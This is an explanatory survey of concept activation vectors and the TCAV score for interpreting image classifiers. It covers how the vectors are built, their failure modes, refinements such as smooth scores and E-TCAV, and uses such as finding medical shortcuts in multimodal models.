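Net2Vec depends on a large labelled collection. Kim and colleagues wanted a method for anyone who can gather a few dozen pictures of a concept, whether or not the network saw such pictures in training. They obtain a concept activation vector (CAV) as follows:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer, flattened into one long vector per picture.
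3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, on the side of the concept pictures, and scale it to length 1.

The boundary is the flat surface where the classifier's weighted sum plus its constant equals zero. The weights give the direction at right angles to this surface, called the normal. Moving along the normal raises the classifier's score faster than moving in any other direction.

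In one case, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough for a useful result. The second set of pictures needn't be random. Kim and colleagues get a vector for stripes as opposed to other textures by training the classifier to distinguish striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones.

Kim and colleagues checked some concept activation vectors (CAVs) by sorting new pictures by their cosine similarity to the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a vector learned from pictures of chief executives, pinstripes came out on top. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a vector learned from pictures of female models, the top three all showed women. A CAV picks up whatever the concept pictures have in common, including features not covered by its name. These checks have the same weakness as Szegedy and colleagues' lists of top pictures.

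Kim and colleagues warn that a set of random pictures also produces a CAV. A flattened layer has far more activations than the hundred or so pictures a typical classifier trains on, so only the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures is informative.

### Accuracy by layer and concept

Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy at every layer. It was high throughout the network for colours, but for objects and people it rose towards the output. They treated the accuracy as a lower bound on what a layer has learned.

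For textures, the trend across layers is less clear. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) trained CAVs for Broden's textures with 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones. In a published ResNet-50, the classifiers were right 87% of the time on average over five layers and 98% at the last of them. But in a ResNet-50 that they trained themselves and followed through training, the classifiers from the third of its four blocks did best and those from the last did worst. They don't comment on the difference. The texture "wave" also fell from first among all textures in the first block to 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

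High accuracies such as 98% also depend on how the two sets of pictures differ. The texture fills the frame in Broden's texture pictures, while the random pictures came from ImageNet and mostly show objects. A classifier for "striped" could therefore do well partly by recognising close-ups. On chest X-rays, where both sets contain the same kind of picture, accuracy for medical concepts such as fluid around the lungs averaged only about 72%. These concepts may be harder to classify, so the lower accuracy is at most weak evidence that differences between the sets raised the other scores.

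### Which classifier to use

"A linear classifier" leaves open how to choose the weights, and different methods give different directions.

A support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice for CAVs, finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. The pictures at or inside the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Ridge classification fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares, with a penalty on large weights.

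The simplest method doesn't train a classifier at all. Schmalwasser and colleagues average the activations of the concept pictures and subtract the average of all pictures, which gives the same direction as subtracting the average of the random pictures. If μ_c and μ_r are the averages of the two sets, the direction is

v ∝ μ_c − μ_r

A classical method, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), instead uses Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r), where the matrix Σ describes how the activations vary within each set. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot. If they vary equally in every direction, LDA gives the same direction as μ_c − μ_r. Schmalwasser and colleagues connect LDA to SVMs through an older result that an SVM finds the same direction as LDA applied to the support vectors alone. In large layers most pictures are support vectors, including 77% of the concept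 pictures and 98% of the random ones in ResNet-50's last layer.

The table compares the methods on two networks. Similarity is the average cosine between CAVs for the same concept trained with different random pictures.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 similarity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 89% | 0.79 | 83% | 0.75 |
| SVM | 87% | 0.40 | 81% | 0.39 |
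| Logistic regression | 92% | 0.65 | 82% | 0.59 |
| Ridge classification | 93% | 0.60 | 82% | 0.51 |
| LDA | 72% | 0.08 | 89% | 0.56 |

The first four methods are almost equally accurate, but some give much more stable directions than others. LDA does badly on ResNet-50, probably because a hundred or so pictures are far too few to estimate how 100,000 numbers vary together. The difference of means was 46 times faster than the SVM on average.

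The difference of means is stable partly because the concept pictures stay the same in every run and only the average of the random pictures changes, whereas the SVM is retrained each time by a procedure that is itself random. A stable direction can still be wrong. In layer 10 of ViT-B/16, an SVM recognised one concept with 95% accuracy, while the difference of means reached 55%, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the averages of the concept and random pictures lie close together compared with the spread of the pictures. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and the difference of means was more accurate in most of those cases.

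### How a distractor misleads a classifier

A direction that separates pictures with a concept well from pictures without it can still differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to distractors, which are variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept but overlaps with its direction.

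Suppose a layer has two units, and every activation vector has the form s(1, 0) + d(1, 1). Here s represents the concept and is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for plain ones, while d is a distractor, such as the picture's brightness. Unit 1 then has the value s + d, and unit 2 has the value d.

| Picture | s | d | Activations | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
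| Plain, bright | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Striped, dark | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Striped, bright | 1 | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 |

Stripes affect only unit 1, but unit 1 alone can't identify striped pictures, because its value is 3 for the bright plain picture and 1 for the dark striped one. Subtracting unit 2 removes the brightness and leaves exactly s, so the best classifier points along (1, −1). However, adding stripes to a plain picture moves the activations along (1, 0), 45 degrees away from the classifier's direction. The negative weight on unit 2 corrects for brightness and doesn't mean that stripes lower unit 2.

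If each unit also has random noise of its own, the best classifier lies between these two directions. If the activations are normally distributed and d has three times the variance of the noise, the classifier's weights are proportional to (4, −3), and its cosine with the concept's direction is 0.8. A stronger distractor turns the classifier further from the concept's direction.

The difference of means gives the correct direction in this example. The striped pictures average (2.5, 1.5) and the plain ones average (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting gives (1, 0), because the average brightness, the second coordinate, is the same in both sets.

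The difference of means gives the true direction here only because s and d are independent. If the striped pictures are brighter than the plain ones by δ on average, the difference of means is (1, 0) + δ(1, 1), or (1 + δ, δ). With δ = 1 it is (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from the true direction. With δ = −1 it is (0, −1), at right angles to the true direction. The classifier still finds (1, −1) in all these cases and detects the stripes without error. The difference of means therefore requires contrast pictures that match the concept pictures in everything except the concept, and random photographs often won't match them that closely.

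Pahde and colleagues arrive at the difference of means from another starting point. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Their "pattern-based CAV" does the reverse and predicts each unit's activation from the label, which gives

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where a is the activation vector and t the label. For labels with two values, they prove that this equals the difference of means. It is thus the same direction that Schmalwasser and colleagues compute, although they proposed it mainly for its speed. They also count its high cosine with the SVM's direction in its favour, whereas Pahde and colleagues consider the SVM's direction mistaken. The two results are compatible, since the average cosine for ResNet-50 was 0.84, which still leaves an angle of 33 degrees.

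### Tests with inserted concepts

Measuring such errors in a real network requires knowing the true direction. Pahde and colleagues obtained it by making pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept and subtracting one picture's activations from the other's. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and raised the brightness of X-rays of children's hands. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, with each class defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. For these pairs, they swapped that part for another.

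In VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM, however, was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. As Pahde and colleagues mislabelled more pictures as having a timestamp, the classifiers' vectors quickly got worse, while the difference of means hardly changed.

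This test somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction is also defined as a difference in activations. That definition is right for studying what adding a concept does to a layer, but Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend a classifier for deciding whether a picture contains the concept.

They also tested whether a more accurate direction is more useful. They had put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures, so that the networks learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. Then they trained the networks further, penalizing any change in the output along the timestamp's CAV. If the CAV is accurate, the network should stop relying on timestamps. The table gives the accuracy on test pictures that all have a timestamp.

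| Network | No penalty | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

The gain was large for VGG16, and its accuracy on pictures without timestamps fell only from 82% to 80%. In the vision transformer and ResNet-50, logistic regression did nearly as well. For band-aids, which really appear in some of the skin photographs, the SVM and the difference of means never differed by more than one percentage point. The networks had relied little on band-aids, so there was less to correct.

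### Variation with the random pictures

Two people who use the same concept pictures but different random pictures get different CAVs. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) analyzes this variation for CAVs trained by logistic regression. If the concept pictures stay fixed and the number of random pictures, N, grows, then under mild conditions the variance of the CAV, summed over all its coordinates, falls in proportion to 1/N. The paper's measurements on a ResNet, for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures, fit this rate.

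The same doesn't hold for the TCAV score, which measures how many pictures of a class have a positive sensitivity to the concept. If a picture's sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign, so the score may keep varying however large N becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using one run with many random pictures to stabilise the CAV, and averaging several runs of modest size to stabilise the score.

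Their result covers only the variation that comes from the random pictures. The concept pictures stay fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the CAV would change if someone collected another 50 pictures of stripes. A larger N also doesn't remove a distractor. If striped pictures are brighter than random ones, more random pictures give a more precise estimate of a direction that includes brightness. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with more than 60 concept pictures, and they recommend using at least 60.

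### Concepts that don't fit one vector

A single vector can also fail because the concept isn't uniform. Suppose the concept is "lamp", and 90% of the concept pictures show table lamps while the rest show ceiling lamps. Table lamps move a layer's activations from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and ceiling lamps move them to (0, 1). If the random pictures stay at (0, 0), the difference of means is (0.9, 0.1). Scaled to length 1, this vector has a dot product of 0.99 with table lamps and 0.11 with ceiling lamps. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore finds every table lamp and misses every ceiling lamp, yet accuracy on the concept pictures is still 90%. Zhou and colleagues' scene network had six units for different types of lamp, which suggests that such sub-groups are realistic.

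One way to detect them is to fit a separate vector, known as a local concept embedding, for each picture and look for clusters among the vectors. In the example, this would produce one cluster near (1, 0) and a smaller one near (0, 1).

In other cases no direction works, however carefully one chooses the pictures. Suppose that half of the concept pictures lie at (1, 0), the other half at (−1, 0), and the random pictures at (0, 0). The difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the concept pictures from the random ones. A nonlinear rule can separate them, such as requiring the square of unit 1's activation to exceed 0.5.

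Wenkmann and Garreau mention two methods that allow non-linear boundaries. Concept activation regions represent a concept as a region of any shape, rather than everything on one side of a flat boundary. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activation vectors are, and count an activation as having the concept if it resembles the concept examples more than the others. Concept gradients represent the concept as a non-linear function of the activations and use the direction in which that function rises fastest, which can differ from picture to picture. If the function is the square of unit 1's activation, the direction is (1, 0) for pictures where unit 1 is positive and (−1, 0) for pictures where it is negative.

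The more shapes a boundary can take, the more easily it fits accidental features of a few dozen pictures, so success on the training pictures is even weaker evidence that the classifier has learned the concept than it is for a linear classifier. If only a curved boundary can separate a concept, the layer contains the concept but doesn't represent it as a single direction. That counts against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that networks represent every concept as a single direction.

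### When the network ignores the concept

A network may not use a concept even if a classifier can read that concept from it. Pahde and colleagues tested what different CAVs indicate in this case. Their model has two inputs and separates two classes using the weights (1, −1). Some examples of the first class also have a concept that moves them along (1, 1), which does not change the model's score.

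They then added a distractor and rotated it through a range of angles. The difference of means gave the correct sensitivity of zero at every angle, but the sensitivity computed with the SVM's vector changed with the distractor's angle, even though the model and the concept stayed the same. An inaccurate CAV can therefore suggest that a concept affects the network's output when it doesn't.

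## Measuring a prediction's sensitivity to a concept: the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues test whether a prediction depends on a concept, and not just whether a layer contains it, by measuring how the score of a class, such as zebra, responds to a tiny step along the CAV. They repeat this for many pictures of zebras to get the TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score.

### Concept sensitivity

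Let f(x) be the layer's activations for a picture x, and let h be the function by which the rest of the network turns activations into the score of one class. If v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, the concept sensitivity of the picture is

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The class score is the logit, the number the network computes for a class before it converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. The gradient ∇h has one number per activation, which is the rate at which the class score changes as that activation increases. Software computes the gradient with the same backward pass used in training. Once a picture's gradient is known, testing another concept in the same layer takes only one more dot product.

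Saliency maps, an older way to explain a prediction, also use gradients, but they measure the effect of each pixel. A map may show that the zebra's flank matters without showing whether its stripes or its outline matter. Concept sensitivity is a single number for a concept the researcher chose.

We can calculate it in the toy layer with three units, where "red" is the direction (1, 0, 0) and "striped" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose three pictures of zebras have these gradients:

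| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" | Sensitivity to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| B | (0.1, 1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | (0.1, −3, 0.5) | −1.4 | 0.1 |

For picture A, the sensitivity to "striped" is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The gradient differs between pictures because each picture switches on different ReLUs in the later layers.

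### From sensitivities to a score

The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures)

The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures with a positive sensitivity, so it ignores the size of each sensitivity. In the example, "striped" is positive for two of the three zebras and scores 0.67, while "red" scores 1. By this measure red matters more to the zebra class, even though a step towards "striped" changes the score of picture A twenty times as fast as a step towards "red". Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) add in *α-TCAV* that zero counts the same as a negative value. A concept with exactly no effect on any picture therefore scores 0, just like one that lowers the class score for every picture.

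Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead. The averages in the example are 0.27 for "striped" and 0.1 for "red", which puts the two in the more sensible order. But positive and negative values cancel in an average. If picture C had a sensitivity of −2.2, "striped" would average zero even though the prediction is sensitive to it for all three pictures.

Both measures are also limited because they use a derivative, which describes only the effect of a tiny step. If a later ReLU is just below its threshold, the derivative doesn't include the effect of a slightly larger step that would switch it on.

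### Testing against 0.5

Even random pictures produce a CAV, and any CAV produces a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different set of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Scores from a meaningless direction should average 0.5 because the direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way.

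A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses tested, m, because more tests give more chances of a false positive. Kim and colleagues set m to 2, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. This threshold is lenient for a large search, since testing 20 concepts in 10 layers takes 200 tests, and about 5 would pass even if no concept had any effect.

The test rejects some high scores that arise by chance. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its scores weren't consistent enough to pass. In the layers where scores passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

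However, a small effect can pass the test. The t-test divides the average score's distance from 0.5 by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is 1.1 standard errors after 30 runs, which isn't significant, but 4.5 after 500 runs, which is highly significant. The score also counts only signs, so even an average of 1 can come from tiny sensitivities, as for "red" in the toy example.

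The repeated runs also use the same concept pictures. If every striped picture happens to show an animal, the CAV will reflect animals as well as stripes in all 500 runs, and the result will still pass the test for consistency.

### Comparing related concepts

The CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions, so the concepts may get similar scores. Kim and colleagues separate such concepts with relative CAVs, which replace the random pictures in the second set with pictures of the competing concepts, as in the earlier example of stripes against dots and meshes. Features common to both sets, such as a texture that fills the frame, then have little influence on the direction.

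A relative score compares one concept with another, so a concept can get a high relative score even if it lowers the class score. Suppose that a step from random pictures towards stripes lowers the class score by 1, and a step towards dots lowers it by 3. A step from dots towards stripes then raises the class score by 2, so "striped" gets a high relative score. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the sign of every sensitivity, so if one concept scores 0.8, the other must score 0.2, apart from pictures with zero sensitivity.

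### What TCAV found in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied relative CAVs to every layer of GoogLeNet and to the last three layers of Inception V3. Many results matched common sense. For example, the fire engine class was sensitive to red, and the zebra class to stripes. These results make the method plausible but aren't a strong test of it, because nobody knew the networks' true sensitivities.

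The dumbbell result is more informative. In a TCAV test with only 30 pictures per concept, "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts tested. Earlier researchers had generated pictures to activate a network's dumbbell output, and these showed an arm holding the dumbbell. Two different methods thus suggest that networks learned arms as part of a dumbbell's appearance, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show people holding them.

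In TCAV tests, "female" was also highly relevant to the apron class, and the ping-pong ball class was sensitive to race. Neither network had learned gender or race as a class. These findings are good reasons to check a classifier for bias, but they don't show which visual feature is responsible. Pictures of women may share clothing, hair or settings that the network associates with aprons.

The race concept had a stronger effect in layers near the output, while stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues take high scores near the output as evidence that a concept influences the prediction more directly.

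They also tried adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make a network choose a wrong class. They got the network to classify essentially random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and an almost unchanged picture of something else as a zebra with 99%. For both, the TCAV scores for textures were distributed differently from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual scores could help detect adversarial examples, though they don't claim to have built a defence.

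### A concept the doctor would have played down

The medical test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors grade by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are small bulges in blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to one they don't.

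For grade 1, the concept HMA, which Kim and colleagues describe as aneurysms, also had a fairly high score, although it appears more often in grade 2 pictures. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

The match between the score and the error is suggestive, but it doesn't explain the error. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that a step towards HMA usually raises the network's grade 1 output, which by itself would make the network more likely to choose grade 1. To cause the mistake, HMA would have to raise the grade 2 output by more. The TCAV score is computed for one class at a time, so the score for grade 1 doesn't show whether this happens. Applying the same formula to the difference between the two outputs would have tested this more directly. Kim and colleagues also didn't report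 reducing the network's reliance on HMA to see whether the errors went away.

### When the class score is linear

In many convolutional classifiers, including ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, only one linear layer comes after the final averaging. The class score is then a weighted sum of the averaged activations plus a constant:

h(a) = w · a + b

The gradient of this function is w for every picture, so every picture has the same sensitivity, w · v. Either all the sensitivities are positive or none are. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove that the TCAV score at such a layer can only be 0 or 1.

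This is a serious problem for irrelevant concepts. Suppose the class score is 4 × (unit 2) − 3 × (unit 3), so a step along "striped" has no effect. An estimated CAV is never exactly (0, 0.6, 0.8). If one run gives (0, 0.61, 0.79), the sensitivity is 0.07 and the TCAV score is 1. If the next gives (0, 0.59, 0.81), the sensitivity is −0.07 and the score is 0. Neither score shows that the concept has no effect, which is visible only when the scores from many runs average near 0.5.

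When the true sensitivity is zero, using more pictures brings the estimate closer to zero, but the estimate is still equally likely to be positive or negative. In a simple model by Schnoor and colleagues, the estimated sensitivity is normally distributed around its true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of pictures used for the CAV. The chance that the estimate is positive is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is zero, this chance is one half for every N.

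If μ is small but not zero, the chance of a score of 1 moves towards 0 or 1 as N grows. The same weak effect (μ/σ = 0.02) gives a score of 1 in 58% of runs with 100 pictures and in 98% of runs with 10,000.

In earlier layers the gradient varies between pictures, so the score can fall between 0 and 1. But the sensitivity still changes sign for pictures where it is near zero. Wenkmann and Garreau give this as the reason that using more random pictures often doesn't make the score steadier.

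### Soft votes instead of signs

Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the all-or-nothing sign with a smooth function. Each picture contributes Φ(αS(x)), which is close to 1 for a large positive sensitivity, close to 0 for a large negative one, and ½ at zero. The parameter α sets how steep the function is. As α approaches zero, every picture's contribution approaches ½, and as α grows without limit, the score approaches the original TCAV score.

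What counts as a large sensitivity depends on how precisely the CAV is known. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each picture's sensitivity by its standard error τ(x), which they calculate from the covariance of the CAV and the picture's gradient. The class score becomes the average over pictures of

Φ(κ · S(x)/τ(x))

where κ is a number that they choose in one of two ways. With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation either way. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the result has the same expected value as the usual average over s separate runs and a variance that is no larger, although it needs only one CAV.

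Suppose τ is 0.5 for all three zebras and κ is 1. The contributions to "striped" are 1.00, 0.66 and 0.00, and the score is 0.55. If another run changes picture B's sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.2, the score falls to 0.45, while the original TCAV score falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The score for "red" is 0.58, compared with an original TCAV score of 1, because a sensitivity of 0.1 is well within the error.

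The smooth score is steadier, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of neutral concepts. These are the variances that the formulas in *α-TCAV* give for a single picture with a true sensitivity of zero:

| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Sign from one CAV | 0.250 |
| Average of signs from five CAVs | 0.050 |
| Smooth score, κ = ½ (matches five CAVs) | 0.032 |
| Smooth score, κ = 1 (probability) | 0.083 |

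The first value is the largest variance possible for a number between 0 and 1. None of the four values falls as the number of pictures grows. For the smooth scores, this is because a smaller standard error also makes the function steeper. The probability version also doesn't measure the size of the sensitivity. With a hundred times as many pictures, τ would shrink to 0.05 and the contribution of "red" would rise from 0.58 to 0.98, although its sensitivity would still be 0.1.

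Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all available pictures, and Wenkmann and Garreau advise averaging several runs, but these recommendations are for different scores. Averaging runs is better when the score counts signs, and a smooth score makes separate runs unnecessary. However, splitting the pictures between runs makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average towards 0.5. If one CAV trained on all the pictures gave a positive sign with probability 0.98, each of five CAVs trained on a fifth of them would do so with probability 0.81.

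In an experiment on bird photographs, with ten visual attributes and ten species, the original score varied most between repetitions and the version with κ = ½ varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the smooth score would add little for someone who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

### A consistent score from the wrong direction

The bird experiment also has an error that smoothing can't remove. Some attributes are common in certain species and rare in others, so a CAV trained on all birds with and without an attribute partly separates species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second CAV by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. The two CAVs could give considerably different shares of pictures with a positive sensitivity. For some smooth scores, the error measured against the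 within-species CAV even rose slightly with more data, because the estimates settled on the wrong direction.

A distractor can produce such an error even where the concept has no effect. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0), but the best classifier points along (1, −1). Suppose that a class score is −1 × (unit 2), so it responds to darkness and ignores stripes, and its gradient is (0, −1). The true sensitivity to stripes is zero, but the classifier's CAV, scaled to (0.71, −0.71), gives 0.71. The measured sensitivity is positive for every picture in every run, so the TCAV score is 1 and easily passes the significance test.

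TCAV can also make the opposite error and score stripes as irrelevant when they affect the prediction. If the class score is unit 1 + unit 2, adding stripes raises it, but the dot product of its gradient (1, 1) with the classifier's CAV is zero.

### Disagreement between layers

A concept can have a high score in one layer and a low score in the next. Kim and colleagues read such differences as information about where in the network a concept has influence. Aslam and colleagues see them mainly as a problem, since users can't tell which layer's score to trust. Both can be right, because each layer has its own CAV, and a difference in scores may come from the network or from a badly estimated direction.

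Aslam and colleagues measured how well each of the last layers agrees with the averaged layer before the output. Their agreement score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. They compared CAVs from an SVM with CAVs from the difference of means, called SignalCAV. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on photographs of skin lesions and animal classes from ImageNet.

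| Layers before the averaged layer | Skin, means | Skin, SVM | ImageNet, means | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

They conclude that the layers in the final block strongly agree. That holds for the skin lesions, but on ImageNet agreement was only 0.24, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The ImageNet test may not be typical, because it used only one concept, stripes, with classes such as zebra, lion and tiger. Other exceptions include a DenseNet trained on faces, where agreement was only 0.20 for the layer directly before the averaged one.

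The difference of means made scores more repeatable in most tests. In ResNet-50, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on skin lesions and from 0.13 to 0.05 on ImageNet, though it didn't fall on a set of synthetic shapes. A good part of TCAV's instability therefore comes from the SVM. On ImageNet, however, the difference of means gave scores that agreed less well between layers. Aslam and colleagues suspect that its directions were worse there, and they recommend the SVM in such cases.

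E-TCAV calculates the score only at the averaged layer and uses it for the last few layers before it. This saves time because standard TCAV sends every picture of the class through the network and back to get its gradient, while the averaged layer needs a single dot product, w · v. In the paper's tests, this reduced running time by 13% to 32%. That seems a small saving for a score that can only be 0 or 1 in each run and that, on ImageNet, often differs from the score it replaces.

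### Splitting a class score into concepts

At the same linear layer where TCAV can only answer yes or no, another method gives graded answers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write the weights of a class as a sum of concept directions:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is the direction of a labelled concept, each s is a positive number, and r is a residual that the concepts don't account for. Taking the dot product of both sides with a picture's activations a splits its class score into a contribution s(q · a) from each concept, plus r · a and the constant b.

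In the toy layer, suppose a class for awnings has the weights (2, 3, 4), which equal 2 × "red" + 5 × "striped". The red and white awning has the activations (4, 3, 4), so red contributes 2 × 4 = 8 to its class score and stripes contribute 5 × 5 = 25. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1, because w · v is positive for both.

The directions come from linear classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained to locate 660 objects and parts in the Broden pictures. To decompose a class, they add one concept at a time, choosing the one that leaves the smallest residual while keeping all the numbers s positive. They exclude negative numbers because "not a sofa" is harder to understand as part of an explanation. Because the class score depends on an average over positions, they can also map where in the picture each contribution comes from.

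For one picture of a living room, walls contributed 24.8% of the score, a sofa 9.3% and a table 6.3%, while the residual made up 40.2%. For a topiary garden, hedges contributed 21.0% and the residual 46.0%. The breakdown of a class also varied between networks. "Shoe" was important for shoe shops in all of them, but VGG16 also relied on "boot" and "price tag", and AlexNet on "glass" and "check-in desk".

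The contributions always add up to the network's score, and the residual shows how much remains unexplained. TCAV has no equivalent of this residual. But the equation would balance for any set of vectors, whether or not their labels are right. The topiary garden also got 6.6% from "tail" and 4.5% from "sheep". The direction for sheep probably just happened to fit part of the remaining weights, perhaps because a clipped bush looks woolly. This is more likely than that the network uses sheep as evidence for a topiary garden. The size of each contribution also depends on which other concepts are in the list, whereas TCAV tests each concept separately.

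### Medical shortcuts in multimodal models

Multimodal models take text and pictures and answer in text, so they have no fixed list of classes. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted TCAV to these models in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They replaced the class score with the log-probability that the model completes a prompt about a skin lesion with the word "malignant", and took the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt.

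Janizek and colleagues' method also removes the need to collect concept pictures. CLIP, a pair of networks that matches pictures with captions, scores how well each of some 20,000 words fits each picture. For each word, a ridge regression then finds the direction in the model's activations that best predicts these scores. Janizek and colleagues average the sensitivities instead of counting their signs, and test whether the average differs from zero over repeated resampling of the pictures. Their Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of words, so it is far stricter than Kim and colleagues' correction.

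They first checked the method on models they had trained further on pictures of simple shapes, where they could measure the real effect of each feature. The correlation between the sensitivities and these effects was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for the other two pairs, left/right and top/bottom.

The skin lesion experiments used OpenFlamingo, a family of multimodal models with public weights. Among the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are small bleeds under the skin. The pictures furthest along these directions showed blue and purple ink. Dermatologists use such ink to mark lesions for biopsy, so the model was responding to a sign that a doctor suspected cancer rather than to a sign of cancer. Once the prompt included solved examples, ink was no longer a significant concept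 for lighter skin, but it still was for darker skin.

Janizek and colleagues then drew ink dots on generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy in exactly the cases the method had indicated. A second set of generated pictures confirmed that the larger of two OpenFlamingo models rated lesions on faces and scalps as less likely to be malignant than lesions on plain skin. The method had indicated this through words such as "collar", "neck" and "hair".

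On chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the top concepts when the model distinguished normal from abnormal pictures. This meant pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors, which again show that a doctor thought the patient was ill. The paper reports no test with altered pictures for this finding, so the evidence is weaker than for the ink. The method also can't be applied directly to commercial models whose gradients users can't access.

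## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

When TCAV gives "striped" a high score for zebras, nobody can check the score, because nobody knows which concepts an ordinary classifier uses. People accept the result because they expected it, and would probably accept it even if the network recognised zebras by the savannah behind them. To test a method properly, researchers build networks for which they know the answer, at least roughly. They plant a feature in the training pictures, control how useful it is for the task, and check whether the method gives it the right importance.

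### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks on copies of this data that differed only in how noisy the captions were. Without noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network trained on reliable captions can classify a picture by the caption, the object, or both.

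The noise level doesn't show which of these a network learned, so Kim and colleagues tested all four networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object itself, and if it fell, the network had relied on the caption. They then learned one CAV from each class's pictures and another from captions, shuffling all the other pixels in the captioned pictures, and calculated TCAV scores for both.

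For cabs, accuracy on images without captions and the TCAV score of the image concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose with the noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV closely matches the ground truth.

This result is encouraging, but the test is rather easy and covers only two classes and four networks. The image concept for cabs comes from pictures of cabs, so a step along its direction should raise the cab score in almost any network that can recognise a cab. Accuracy without captions is also only an approximate guide to whether a network relies on the caption or the object. A network that can use either does well without captions, even if a wrong caption would change its prediction.

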